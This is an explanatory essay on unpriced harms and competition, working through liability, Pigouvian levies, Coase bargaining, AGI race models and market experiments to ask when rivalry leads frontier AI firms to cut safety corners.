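# Unpriced externalities: who bears the cost when competing firms cut corners on safety

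## What an unpriced harm is, and who can be made to bear it

An externality, or unpriced harm, is a cost of an activity that falls on outsiders and that the people who decide on the activity or trade in it do not pay. Factory smoke is the textbook case. A mill owner and a cloth merchant agree on a price that leaves out the soot the neighbours have to wash out of their curtains. Economists have worked on the idea for about a century, mostly with pollution and accidents in mind. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models (frontier developers) compete with one another, and the worst accidents people fear from those models would mostly hurt outsiders. These fears concern catastrophic risk, the chance of a rare event with very large losses, from tens of billions of dollars up to human extinction. Many people suspect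 that competition makes firms careless. A narrower claim is that it does so mainly where the harm costs the firm itself little. Judging that claim requires knowing how a harm to others can end up costing the firm that caused it.

### One accident, four groups of victims

A hypothetical firm makes a cleaning solvent at the edge of a town. Occasionally the mixture overheats and forms a poison. A sensor that stops the line would prevent most of the damage, but it costs money and slows production, so the firm might leave it out. Without the sensor, one bad batch can hurt four groups. Fumes corrode the firm's own tanks and shut the plant for a month. Some of the poison goes out in bottles and burns customers' hands. A cloud drifts over the houses next door. The rest seeps into the groundwater and reaches people who are not yet born.

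The firm bears the first loss even if no one intervenes, because its owners have to buy new tanks. Its managers may still spend too little on safety if they underestimate the danger.

Customers can respond to an unsafe product by refusing to buy it or by suing. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that firms with widely sold products have good reason to make them safe even without lawsuits, because buyers who think a product dangerous avoid it or pay less for it. They doubt that suits by injured customers are worth their cost for such products, since for every dollar that reaches a victim, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. Their argument depends on what buyers know, and with complicated products they may know very little. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*,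 a paper from the AI company OpenAI, point out that consumers cannot judge the safety of aviation software for themselves and will have the same trouble with complex machine-learning models.

The people in the houses next door are third parties, meaning that the firm's activity harms them although they are neither the firm nor its customers. They cannot respond by buying less of the solvent, because they never bought it. Polinsky and Shavell give the examples of fishermen after an oil spill and homeowners near an exploding chemical factory. Although they have doubts about customers' lawsuits, they find the case for liability stronger when the victims are third parties. Third parties can sue, press the government for rules, or complain loudly enough that some customers go elsewhere, but each of these routes requires someone else's cooperation.

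A product accident harms the firm's customers, and a non-product accident harms third parties. One defect can cause both. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with suspect brakes, which could endanger pedestrians as well as the people in the car. Their AI example is software that rates, before trial, how risky an accused person is. If the ratings are biased, they harm the accused more than the buyers of the software.

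People not yet born cannot penalise a company today, so somebody alive has to act in their place, usually a government.

A firm's decision depends on the internalised share of an expected harm, which is the fraction that comes back to the firm as a cost, whoever suffers the harm first. It can come back through damages, insurance premiums, lost business or the firm's own losses. For the corroded tanks the share is 1. For customers it may be close to 1 if they are well informed, and far lower if they don't know what is in the bottle. (Economists attribute this last case to poor information and do not usually call it an externality, because the customers traded with the firm, but the firm's temptation to cut corners is the same.) For the neighbours it ranges from 0 if no court will hear them to 1 if courts award full damages and the firm can pay. Third parties are therefore the most likely victims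 of an unpriced harm, but not every harm to them is unpriced.

### When leaving out a safety step is corner-cutting

Corner-cutting means leaving out a safety measure whose benefit to everyone affected exceeds its cost. Some measures cost more than they save, so a firm that omits one has not necessarily done anything wrong. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives a small example in which an accident causes a loss of 100 and the injurer chooses among three levels of care. The first five columns below are Shavell's, and the last extends his figures to a firm that bears half of the loss.

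| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Total cost to everyone | Cost to a firm that bears half the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 8 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 10 |

Moderate care costs 3 and reduces accident losses by 5. High care would cost another 3 and reduce losses by only 2 more, so a firm that stops at moderate care isn't cutting corners, even though some preventable accidents will happen. A firm that owes its victims nothing takes no care, because care would cost it money and bring it no benefit. A firm that pays for every loss bears the same total cost of care and accidents as society does, so it chooses moderate care.

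The firm that bears half the loss leaves the measure out, since 7.5 is less than 8. On these figures, it would include the measure only if it bore more than 60 per cent of the loss (the cost of 3 divided by the saving of 5). A firm can therefore bear more than half of the harm it causes and still leave out the measure.

### Pigou's tax and Coase's bargain

The standard remedy goes back to the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou. *The Economics of Welfare* (first published in 1920) described what are now called externalities, though Pigou never used the word. In these cases, one person provides a paid service to another and in doing so harms others who have no way to enforce compensation. Pigou wrote that factory smoke damages buildings and vegetables and makes people pay for extra laundry and lighting, so money spent on preventing smoke brings benefits that the spender does not receive. The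 solvent firm's sensor is the same kind of expense.

Pigou also explained why the buyer and the seller will not correct the harm themselves. In his example, a landowner keeps game, and his rabbits overrun the next farm. If the farmer is his tenant, they can allow for the damage in the rent, but if the farmer is a stranger, they have no contract in which to do so. The state can tax the harmful activity or subsidise the beneficial one, and Pigou pointed to Britain's petrol duty and car licence tax, which paid for the roads that motorists wore out. Economists now call such a charge a Pigouvian tax. Where the harm is a risk of accident, a plainer name is "risk levy", meaning a charge equal to the expected harm that an activity does to others, so that the firm decides as if it bore that harm.

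Forty years later, Ronald Coase objected in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the harm is reciprocal. Sparing the victim hurts the injurer, so the useful question is which harm is smaller. He argued that the two parties could often settle this themselves. Suppose a cattle-raiser's third steer would trample another $3 worth of a neighbour's crops. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, the steer costs him $3. If it doesn't, the farmer would offer him up to $3 to get rid of the steer, and by keeping the animal he gives up that money. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it earns him more than $3 above its other costs. The herd is therefore the same size under either rule, and the law affects only which of the two men is richer.

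Medema (2020) gives the careful modern version, known as the Coase theorem, in which rational people allocate resources efficiently whoever holds the legal rights at the start, provided transactions cost nothing. The allocation is also the same in every case only if, among other things, wealth does not limit the values people can express. With dangerous activities, wealth plainly does limit them. A family with $50,000 cannot offer a firm $1 million to keep poison out of the family's well, however much they value their health.

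The larger difficulty is the cost of bargaining, as Coase himself said. The parties have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. For a farmer and a cattle-raiser that might take an afternoon. For the solvent firm and a whole town it is a serious obstacle, and where an accident could reach millions of people who do not know they are at risk, no such bargain will happen. Nobody can say beforehand who the victims will be, so the firm would have to deal with everyone within reach. Each of them has little at stake. An expected harm of $15 million divided among ten million people is $1.50 each, which is not worth the trouble of reading a contract. Each would also benefit from a safer plant without contributing, and so has reason to let the others pay. Some of the victims have not been born yet and cannot bargain at all.

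Coase did not conclude that government should always act, because regulation costs money, officials make mistakes, and doing nothing is sometimes cheapest. He thought government was most likely to improve matters when a harm, such as smoke, affects a great many people. His point about reciprocity also weakens when victims can do nothing to protect themselves. The farmer could put up a fence or leave a strip unplanted, and a tax on cattle that ignored those options might cost more than it saved. In Shavell's contrasting example, an aeroplane crashes into a building, and only the injurer's care makes any difference. For most people, a catastrophe that started inside an AI company would be much more like the aeroplane crash.

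### The size of the levy

A levy should cover the part of the harm that the firm does not already feel. In words, it is the added probability of harm, times the size of the harm, times the share that does not return to the firm:

levy = Δp × H × (1 − s)

Here Δp is how much the firm's conduct raises the chance of an accident, H is the loss if the accident happens, and s is the internalised share. Suppose that running the line without a sensor adds a 1 per cent chance of a $2,000 harm, and that the firm bears a quarter of any harm. The expected harm is 0.01 × $2,000 = $20. The firm already expects to bear $5 of this, so the levy is $20 × 0.75 = $15.

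With the levy in place, the firm bears the whole $20. A $12 sensor that removes the risk is now worth buying, though it was not when it saved the firm only $5. The firm would still refuse a $25 sensor, and rightly, since it would cost more than the harm it prevented. The factor (1 − s) avoids charging the firm twice for the share it already bears. Without it, the government would collect $20 from a firm that already bore $5, and the firm would then pay up to $25 to prevent a $20 harm.

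The levy is the product of all three quantities, so an error in any of them changes it proportionally. If one expert puts the added chance at 0.1 per cent and another at 10 per cent, the levy in the example runs from $1.50 to $150. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list this problem among the main objections to corrective taxes, since too low a rate leaves part of the harm unpriced and too high a rate discourages useful activity. They call the probability and expected harm of catastrophic risk from frontier models inherently speculative. The formula also treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $2,000 as no worse than a certain loss of $20, which is reasonable for small sums but much less so for a disaster from which a country could not recover.

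### How harm ordinarily comes back, and the claim to test

Even without a levy, firms can be made to bear the cost of harm through liability, insurance and reputation. Under strict liability, a court orders whoever caused the harm to compensate the victim in every case. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) describes the negligence rule, under which the injurer owes compensation only if they took less care than the court's standard. Through insurance, a firm pays in advance for the harm it is likely to do, provided that the insurer can tell careful firms from careless ones and sets their premiums accordingly. A firm's reputation matters because customers, investors and staff may leave once they learn what it did. Regulation works differently, since an inspector who demands a sensor changes the firm's conduct without charging it for the harm.

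AI strains all three. Askell and colleagues expect some harms, such as a loss of trust in what people read online, to be too diffuse to trace to one company. They expect others to be too large for a company or its insurer to cover, which leaves the company judgment-proof (unable to pay what a court would award). They correctly add that a disaster wide enough to hurt the developer and its customers is not wholly external to the developer. But a company cannot lose more than everything it has, and the harm could be many times larger.

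Competition makes caution more expensive. A firm that stops to fit a sensor may lose sales to a rival that does not, and with them the first-mover advantage, the extra profit from releasing first. If moderate care in the table above also cost the firm 1 in lost sales, the firm would have to bear 80 per cent of the loss, instead of 60, before it took care. When every firm reasons this way, they can all end up with less safety than they would have chosen together, which people call a race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that late entrants often do better than pioneers. They ask why drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not race like this, and think the most plausible explanation is that firms in established industries already bear more of the cost of their safety failures.

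The general claim to test is that competition lowers safety mainly where firms bear only a small share of the harm they cause. If it is right, economic models should predict when rivalry lowers safety and when it raises it, and traders in laboratory markets should keep trading when the harm falls only on a bystander. Across industries, rivalry should reduce the safety of strangers more than that of customers. Firms should take less care after a change in the law removes their liability, share prices should drop further after product accidents than after non-product ones, and insurers' premiums and exclusions should reflect which harms they expect to pay for. Evidence that rivalry endangers customers as much as strangers, for example, would count against the claim. The evidence for frontier AI is thinner. It consists of the incidents and lawsuits so far, calculations of how much of a catastrophe's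 cost would fall on the developer, and expert forecasts of the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can measure directly.

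## Economic models: when rivalry lowers safety and when it raises it

The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in *AI Governance* (2020) that a high-stakes race for advanced AI makes every party more willing to cut corners on safety, and that competition can similarly erode other things people value, such as privacy. A reader commenting online thought this far too broad. Makers of cars and baby products advertise safety because customers pay extra for it, the reader argued, and when competition does reduce a safety feature, it is usually because customers did not think it worth the money. The reader agreed that competition would make AI less safe, but only because unsafe AI imposes costs on third parties. If it endangered only developers and their customers, the reader thought, AI safety would not be a big problem.

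Dafoe replied that harm to outsiders makes a race much worse, but that a race can waste safety even without such harm. By safety he had meant the developer's own safety (and perhaps the world's), not the customer's. People can rationally accept more danger to themselves to keep up in a contest, and their rivals do the same. He compared this to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays their bid but only one gets the prize.

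Suppose two firms race for a prize worth $100. Each can go faster by taking risks with its own staff and equipment, and its chance of winning equals its share of the two firms' combined expected losses. If one firm accepts an expected loss of $25, the other does best by accepting $25 too, which leaves it with $25 on average (a half chance of $100, less $25). Accepting $16 or $36 would leave it with about $23. Both firms therefore accept $25. If they had agreed to take the same very small risk, each would still have had a half chance of winning and would have kept nearly $50. Rivalry uses up half the value of the prize, even though the firms bear all the losses from their risks and outsiders bear none.

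The waste depends on how much an extra risk improves a firm's odds of winning. Dafoe defined competitive pressure as this rate of improvement. If the winner is drawn by lot, or one firm is too far ahead to catch, extra risk doesn't change the odds, so neither firm has a reason to take it. If the firms are nearly tied, extra risk can improve the odds a lot.

The two positions are closer than they look, because Dafoe also called the race an externality. In his version, though, the victim is the rival, whose chance of winning falls whenever the other firm speeds up, while the reader meant people outside the race. Economists don't usually want to tax harm to rivals, because when a firm loses sales to a better or cheaper product, customers benefit. But when firms race by cutting safety, customers may gain very little.

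### A $10 step that prevents $20 of harm

Suppose a solvent firm in an ordinary market can make a unit for $50. It cuts corners if it leaves out a safety step that would add $10 to that cost and prevent $20 of expected harm.

If customers bear the harm and can see it, they compare products by price plus expected harm. A careless unit priced at $50 with $20 of expected harm costs them $70, while a safe one priced at $60 costs them $60. The safer firm can charge just under $70 and still be the better buy, so it wins the market. A monopolist would make the safe unit too, because its customers would pay $20 more for a unit that costs only $10 more to make. With rivals, a careless firm loses its customers, whereas a careless monopolist only earns less than it could.

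If third parties bear all the harm, customers see only the price. The firm that skips the safety step sells at $50, and the safer firm cannot sell below $60 without losing money. If the careless firm bears part of the $20 harm per unit, its cost rises by that part. With an internalised share of a quarter, a careless unit costs $55 and still undercuts the safe one by $5. With a share of one half, both units cost $60 and the careless firm has no price advantage.

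The threshold is the same for a monopolist. A sole producer that bears a quarter of the harm would have to spend $10 to save itself $5, so it also skips the step. Unpriced harm can therefore lead a firm to cut corners even when it has no rivals, so competition does not cause all the corner-cutting in a competitive industry.

Rivalry takes away the profit that a scrupulous owner might have spent on protecting strangers. Suppose a solvent costs $50 a unit to make, or $60 with a safety step, and buyers would take 100 units if it were free and one fewer for every dollar on the price. A monopolist that skips the step does best to charge $75, sell 25 units and earn $625. If its owner has a conscience or expects an inspector soon, it can take the step, charge $80 and still earn $400. A competitive firm that charged $60 to cover the step would lose all its customers to rivals selling at $50.

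Rivalry also increases the quantity sold. At the competitive price of $50, buyers take 50 units, and the neighbours suffer $1,000 of expected harm, compared with $500 under monopoly. Counting all benefits and costs, including the product's value to buyers, the careless monopoly produces a net gain of $437.50 and the careless competitive market only $250. But a competitive market in which every firm took the step would produce a gain of $800, so making firms pay for the harm is better than restricting their number.

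### When the customers are the ones at risk

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, draws a similar division from a review of mostly theoretical work. He finds that insurers could improve safety much less for product accidents and small risks than for catastrophic non-product accidents, because for the first two, market forces already add to the pressure that liability puts on firms to take care. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research, but a finding that insurers matter most for catastrophic risk is consistent with its interests.) His list of distortions also points to several ways in which the reassuring result for customers may not hold.

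The result fails if buyers cannot see the safety they are paying for. They won't pay more for the safer of two solvents that look alike, so the firm that spent $10 on the step gets none of the $20 back from its customers. The careless rival undercuts it by $10, just as it would if the victims were strangers. Buyers may also see a safety feature and not want it. When another reader pointed out to Dafoe's critic that carmakers took decades to make seat belts standard, the critic replied that only 2 per cent of Ford buyers had paid $27 for the option. That figure does not show whether those buyers had judged the danger correctly.

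Safety research poses a different problem because a firm pays for it once, however many units it sells. Suppose a $1 million study would show how to prevent $20 of harm on every unit, at no further cost, and that buyers would notice. One firm selling 100,000 units would gain $2 million from the study. Four firms selling 25,000 units each would gain only $500,000 apiece, so none would pay for it alone. If rivals can copy the findings, the incentive is weaker still. Firms can avoid this problem by sharing the cost, if they can agree on who pays and competition authorities allow it.

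More rivals can either weaken or strengthen a firm's incentive to protect its reputation. A firm that secretly drops the $10 safety step on 1,000 units saves $10,000 this year. If customers find out and leave for good, a firm earning $30 a unit loses $30,000 a year, which is worth far more than the saving. A firm whose rivals have squeezed its margin to 50 cents loses only $500 a year, worth about $5,000 today at a 10 per cent interest rate, so it gains by cheating. But customers can leave only if they have an alternative, and a monopolist's customers often don't. An industry can also share a reputation. Trout gives the example of an AI accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania. Every developer would lose business, so each has reason to let the others pay for preventing it.

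Competition can even produce too much care. If buyers believe that the $10 step prevents $20 of harm when it prevents only $5, a firm that leaves it out will lose sales, and every firm will spend $10 to prevent $5 of harm. Trout therefore counts distortions that raise care above the efficient level as well as those that lower it.

### How much should a firm pay if its product also does unpaid good?

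So far the firm has been selling its product at cost. New technologies often give buyers much more than they pay for, which complicates the case for making firms bear the harm. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) works out how much liability a firm should bear in that situation, starting with a single developer.

The developer has a technology that may be safe or unsafe, and nobody knows which. If it is safe, the firm makes a profit and consumers enjoy a surplus, meaning the amount by which the product is worth more to them than its price. If it is unsafe, its release causes a catastrophe. Society suffers a harm D and the firm pays a liability L, which is no larger than D. With profit set at 1, surplus at C and the chance of an unsafe technology at λ, a firm that has only one chance to release does so if

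(1 − λ) × 1 > λ × L

whereas society would want the release if

(1 − λ) × (1 + C) > λ × D.

These two tests agree for every value of λ when D/L = 1 + C, or L = D/(1 + C). Choi and colleagues restate the condition in a form that is easier to remember:

unpaid harm / liability = consumer surplus / profit

Suppose a safe product brings the firm a profit of 20 and everyone else a surplus of 80, while an unsafe one does harm of 500. The condition sets liability at a fifth of the harm, or 100, which leaves 400 unpaid (400/100 = 80/20). If the product has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, releasing it is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40 to society. A firm that had to pay for the whole harm would expect 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 500 = −32 and would keep a worthwhile product off the market. If it pays a fifth, it expects 18 − 10 = 8 and releases the product. If the chance of harm were above one in six,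 the release would have a negative expected value for both the firm and society.

This gives AI companies a serious objection to any levy on risk. They could say that their products already do a great deal of good that nobody pays them for, and that charging them for all of the harm without crediting them for any of the benefit would keep useful systems from the public. The objection is arithmetically right, because a firm that bears all of the harm decides well only if it also collects all of the benefits.

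Under this condition the firm must still pay a fifth of the harm in this example, and the payment grows in proportion to the harm. A harm of $10 trillion would require a payment of $2 trillion, which would leave almost any company judgment-proof. The objection also depends on the size of the surplus, which the company has every reason to exaggerate. And the people who enjoy the surplus may not be the people who are hurt; the neighbours, for example, get no solvent.

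Another difficulty is that the firm in the model decides only when to release, not how carefully to build. In the earlier example, a $10 step prevents $20 of harm. A firm that pays for a fifth of any harm saves only $4 by taking the step, so it leaves the step out. Lower liability therefore keeps firms from withholding good products but discourages worthwhile precautions. It would work better to make the firm pay for all the harm and give it a subsidy equal to the surplus. The firm would then release the same products as society would, and would also take the step. Governments do subsidise research that benefits people who don't pay for it, but none could easily measure the surplus from a general-purpose AI model, and the subsidy would cost 80 for every 20 of profit. Choi and colleagues name firms' spending on safety as the natural next thing to add to their model.

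### Why two firms may release too early even when liability is right

The condition holds for one developer. Choi and colleagues then add a second, because they want to know whether firms that have the right incentives as a group will still act badly as rivals. (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, to whose work they relate theirs, study a single developer whose beliefs about the risk the regulator cannot observe.)

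The model now has two periods. In the first, a firm can release its technology and learn for certain whether it is safe, withdrawing it if it is not, or it can hold the technology back and test it privately. The private test never raises a false alarm, but it may miss a danger. If one firm releases first and its product proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market when the other arrives. Choi and colleagues attribute this advantage to the data that early users supply, the firm's use of its own models to build the next ones, and the trouble of switching suppliers. The two technologies may share the same flaws because developers build most AI systems in similar ways, so the model includes a measure of how correlated their risks are.

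In the simplest version, a test catches every danger, so an early release reveals nothing that waiting would not. Suppose, with numbers chosen to fit the model, that the whole market yields a profit of 100 in each period, that the liability is 400, and that the two technologies are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 25 per cent chance of being unsafe. An early release then earns 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 400 = −25 on average in the first period. Two firms acting as one would both wait, release only a safe product in the second period, and expect 75 between them, or 37.5 each. The table shows what each firm expects when they act separately.

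| Share the first firm keeps | Both wait | Releases alone | Waits while the rival releases | Both release early | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37.5 | 42.5 | 7.5 | 25 | Both release early |
| 70% | 37.5 | 27.5 | 22.5 | 25 | Both wait, or both release early |
| 60% | 37.5 | 20 | 30 | 25 | Both wait |

In the first row, releasing early is the better choice whatever the rival does, and both firms end up with 25 when they could have had 37.5. Releasing first gains a firm 30 (a 75 per cent chance of a safe product times an extra 40 per cent of the market), which outweighs the expected loss of 25. In the second row the gain falls to 15. Neither firm would go first, but each would follow if it expected the other to go, because two firms that release together split the early loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out, and it greatly widens the range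 of conditions in which a race can start. In the last row the advantage is too small to matter.

In this example, both firms release early even when liability is set correctly. Suppose buyers gain four times as much as the firms earn and an unsafe release causes harm of 2,000. The condition then gives a liability of 400. Society would be better off if both firms waited, with an expected value of 375 against 250 for early release. Each firm still releases early because going first gains it 30 at the other firm's expense.

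That transfer also weakens the companies' argument about unpaid benefits. A firm can fairly claim credit for a benefit that buyers would not otherwise have had. But if a rival is about to release much the same model, releasing a few months earlier adds little for buyers, and most of the firm's reward is business taken from its competitor.

In this example, a higher liability would stop the race. Once it passed 540, or 27 per cent of the harm and about a third more than the recommended payment, neither firm would release early even if it expected the other to. The higher payment has no drawback if the test is perfect, since the firms would never release an unsafe product in the second period anyway, but with a poor test it could discourage them from releasing a product that was worth the risk. Choi and colleagues would instead reduce the advantage of going first, for example through public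 support for AI models that anyone can download, and encourage more varied research so that rival systems share fewer flaws. Where these tools are too weak, they see a case for direct rules on risky releases, such as those in the European Union's AI Act.

The same table supports Dafoe's reply to his critic. If the consumer surplus is zero and the harm is 400, so that the firm pays for all of it, the figures stay the same. The two firms still race, although nobody outside them bears any cost. But a firm that paid in full for a harm of 2,000 would not release early to gain 30. Firms that pay in full keep racing only when the prize for going first is large compared with the danger, and catastrophic AI risk would not be such a case if developers really could be made to pay.

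Shared flaws strengthen the incentive to race. If the safety of each technology were independent of the other's, the chance that both were safe would be 56 per cent instead of 75 per cent. A firm would then be less likely to face a rival later and would gain less by pre-empting it. In the first row, the gain would fall to 22.5, less than the loss of 25, and a race would be one possible outcome instead of the only one.

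Rivalry can also make firms too cautious. Choi and colleagues find that this happens when the danger is more likely, the test is poorer and the technologies share their flaws, because each firm would like the other to find out whether the product is safe. Suppose liability is 100, there is a 60 per cent chance that both technologies are unsafe, the test catches three dangers in four, and a first mover keeps 60 per cent of the market. If both firms release early, each expects a payoff of 10. If both wait, each expects about 7. If only one releases early, it expects 4 and the other expects 16. So neither releases early, although both would be better off if they did (and so would society, if liability met the condition). At still higher risks, nobody releases early with or without competition. In this model, for a given first-mover advantage, a rise in the risk can therefore move firms from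 racing to excessive caution.

Several of the assumptions favour early release. Firms can withdraw an unsafe product after one period, which ends the damage. If they could not withdraw it, as with an AI model that people have already downloaded, they could not act on what they learned from an early release. Waiting would then look better for society, but firms would still be rewarded for going first. The firms can also always pay the liability, and they divide a market of fixed value without cutting prices. A price war would reduce the gain from winning, which might weaken the incentive to rush, but it would also leave each firm with less money to pay for any harm.

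### More firms, and a race that nobody expects to gain from

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competing firms affects a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do a wide range of mental work as well as people or better. Each firm divides a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms together put more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

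They also identify a critical market size below which a firm can expect to gain from AGI being achieved. Above that size, firms can expect to lose, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a firm that stayed out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

An example with invented figures shows why. Each firm is equally likely to win the race, and the winner gains 200 if there is no catastrophe. A catastrophe costs every firm 100, whether or not it took part. With two firms and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, each expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. With five firms, each takes more risks, and the chance rises to 50 per cent. Each firm now expects 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 100 = −30, and all five would be better off if nobody raced. But if one firm withdraws, the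 other four carry on and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 45 per cent. The firm that left would expect −45, which is worse than −30, so it stays in the race.

The danger to the five firms themselves hardly restrains them. Each firm faces most of the expected loss from a catastrophe whether or not it races, so only the small change in the odds caused by its own choice affects its decision. The share of a harm that a firm internalises therefore can't be inferred from how badly the firm would suffer. A company that would perish along with everyone else is deterred only so far as it believes it can prevent the catastrophe by holding back. A payment that falls only on the firm that caused the harm works differently, because the firm can avoid it by being careful.

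*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. In ordinary research, safety testing takes time and may do some harm to a developer's reputation if it goes badly. In a race for AGI, testing helps determine whether the technology is beneficial or disastrous. Yet each country has reason to skimp on it for fear that the other will build AGI first, and neither government would be held liable in court for the damage.

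In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the danger changes direction at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, they conclude that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, since the firms can then pursue both speed and caution. Restricting computing power might thus make a small race more dangerous. The economists think that mergers, binding commitments to go slowly, and a cautious public project could each help in some circumstances.

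These results assume a strict trade-off between speed and safety. Dafoe notes an exception in his reply to his critic. When some part of safety helps a firm win the race, rivalry encourages that part and lowers only the rest. For instance, customers may refuse to buy a system that ignores their instructions. The result about the number of firms also assumes that total resources stay the same as firms are added, but real entrants may bring new money, or new ideas about safety that the others can copy.

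In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), whether two firms race depends on how dangerous racing is. At every moment each firm chooses a speed between a complete pause and a full race. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's technology has outrun current safety knowledge, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. If the hazard is low, there is an equilibrium (a set of choices from which neither firm wants to depart) in which both race, and none in which firms that start level with the safety frontier hold back together permanently. This is the same race as Dafoe's, but without outsiders. Where the hazard rises in proportion to how far technology is ahead of safety, racing remains an equilibrium for some levels of hazard even if safety advances almost as fast as technology can.

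### How much of the race comes from unpriced harm?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure separately how much firms hurry because they don't pay for the harm they cause and how much because they want to win. In the model, three labs pass through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A faster pace leaves less time for safety research to accumulate before each new level of capability, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three.

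In Gan's model of three racing labs, each lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, because the other two bear the rest. Gan calls this the hazard externality. The contest for the commercial prize also pushes labs to go faster, since a lab that finishes sooner is more likely to win it. In his illustrative figures, the racing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, whereas under a common rule that maximised their joint gain they would take 69 months with a 4.1 per cent chance.

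Removing the contest first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap between these two probabilities, but the contest's share of the gap depends on which force is removed first. A lab that counts only a third of the danger in effect gives three times the weight to every private gain from speed, including the gain from winning, so making it count the whole danger also weakens the contest. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap. This average falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

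These percentages support Dafoe against his critic less strongly than they seem to, for two reasons. First, Gan chose the strength of the contest, rather than observing it, so that the labs in his model would devote half of their computing power to capability research, the pace he had assumed. Impatience and the hazard externality explain only a small part of that pace, so the model attributes the rest to the contest. If real labs hurry because they think the danger is much smaller than 75 per cent, or because their governments are urging them on, the model would attribute that to the contest too. Second, the takeoff figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as a scenario. With a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, or a full-speed probability below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest reproduces the pace he assumed.

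The other reason, which matters more to the claim about third parties, is that the hazard externality in this calculation includes only the harm that labs do to one another. Gan's common rule maximises what the labs stand to gain, and he notes that it leaves out consumers and all losses beyond the labs' own stakes. Both sides of the comparison therefore omit the public, who would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. In this model, three labs that stopped competing and shared every risk to their own businesses would still have no reason to slow down further to protect anyone else.

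## Laboratory markets in which trade harms a bystander

Gan's three labs care only about their own payoffs, as do the firms in most economic models. Real people often care about strangers too, and if the people who run firms do, rivalry might hurt outsiders less than the models predict. Economists test this with small markets in which volunteers trade for money they take home. The experimenter gives each seller a cost and each buyer a value, and the price they agree on divides the difference between them. Every deal also causes a real loss to somebody else. The experimenter can then compare how many people trade with how many accept the same harm when they decide alone, or compare the number of deals with the number people make when trade hurts nobody.

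### Damage that traders ignored

In *Externalities and Corrective Policies in Experimental Markets*, Plott (1983) set up markets of six buyers and six sellers, all students in the Los Angeles area. Every deal lowered the pay of all twelve. The victims were the traders themselves, but most of the damage from any one deal fell on the ten who had no part in it. When trading was heavy, one more deal cost each person about 4 cents. The buyer and the seller each collected a 5-cent commission, so they gained slightly, while the other ten lost about 40 cents between them.

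Traders who ignored the damage would make 24 deals at a price of $2.44, but the group as a whole would earn the most from 13 deals. In the last two rounds of the two markets without a remedy, the students made 24 deals three times and 26 once, at prices within about 2 cents of the predicted price. They knew that each deal cost the others money, but Plott found no sign that this held them back.

Plott also tried three remedies, each in two new markets. The table gives the traders' earnings after the first two rounds, as a share of the most they could have earned.

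| Rule | Share of possible earnings |
|---|---|
| None | −44.5% |
| Only the first 13 deals allowed | 34.4% |
| A tax on each sale | 93.3% |
| 13 permits that traders could buy and sell | 98.3% |

With no rule, the damage exceeded everything the students gained by trading. The limit produced the right number of deals, but whoever agreed first got to trade, including sellers with high costs. The tax, about 36 cents a sale, equalled the damage that one more deal would do at the best quantity, so only deals worth more than the harm were still profitable. Permits worked in much the same way because sellers with low costs bought them from the others. Permits did better than the tax, but the difference means little, since many of the students who used them had taken part in such experiments before. The tax worked as Pigou's theory predicts, but Plott knew the damage to the cent, and nobody who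 sets a real tax on a rare disaster will know it that precisely.

Students who take a few cents from one another may feel no guilt about it. Later experimenters chose harms that people would mind causing.

### The price of a mouse

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, let people trade the lives of laboratory mice. The participants first watched a video of mice suffocating in poison gas. In one setting, 124 people each chose alone between €10 and the life of a mouse, and 57 of them (46 per cent) took the money. In another, a buyer and a seller bargained in each of ten rounds over how to split €20, and a mouse died if they agreed. Of the 36 sellers, 26 (72 per cent) accepted €10 or less at least once. The last setting was a market with seven buyers and nine sellers. In that market, the share willing to trade rose to 76 per cent and the average price of a mouse fell to €5.10, according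 to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013).

When the choice raised no moral question, the setting made little difference. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. They suggested that this happens because traders share the guilt, see other people trading, and focus on money.

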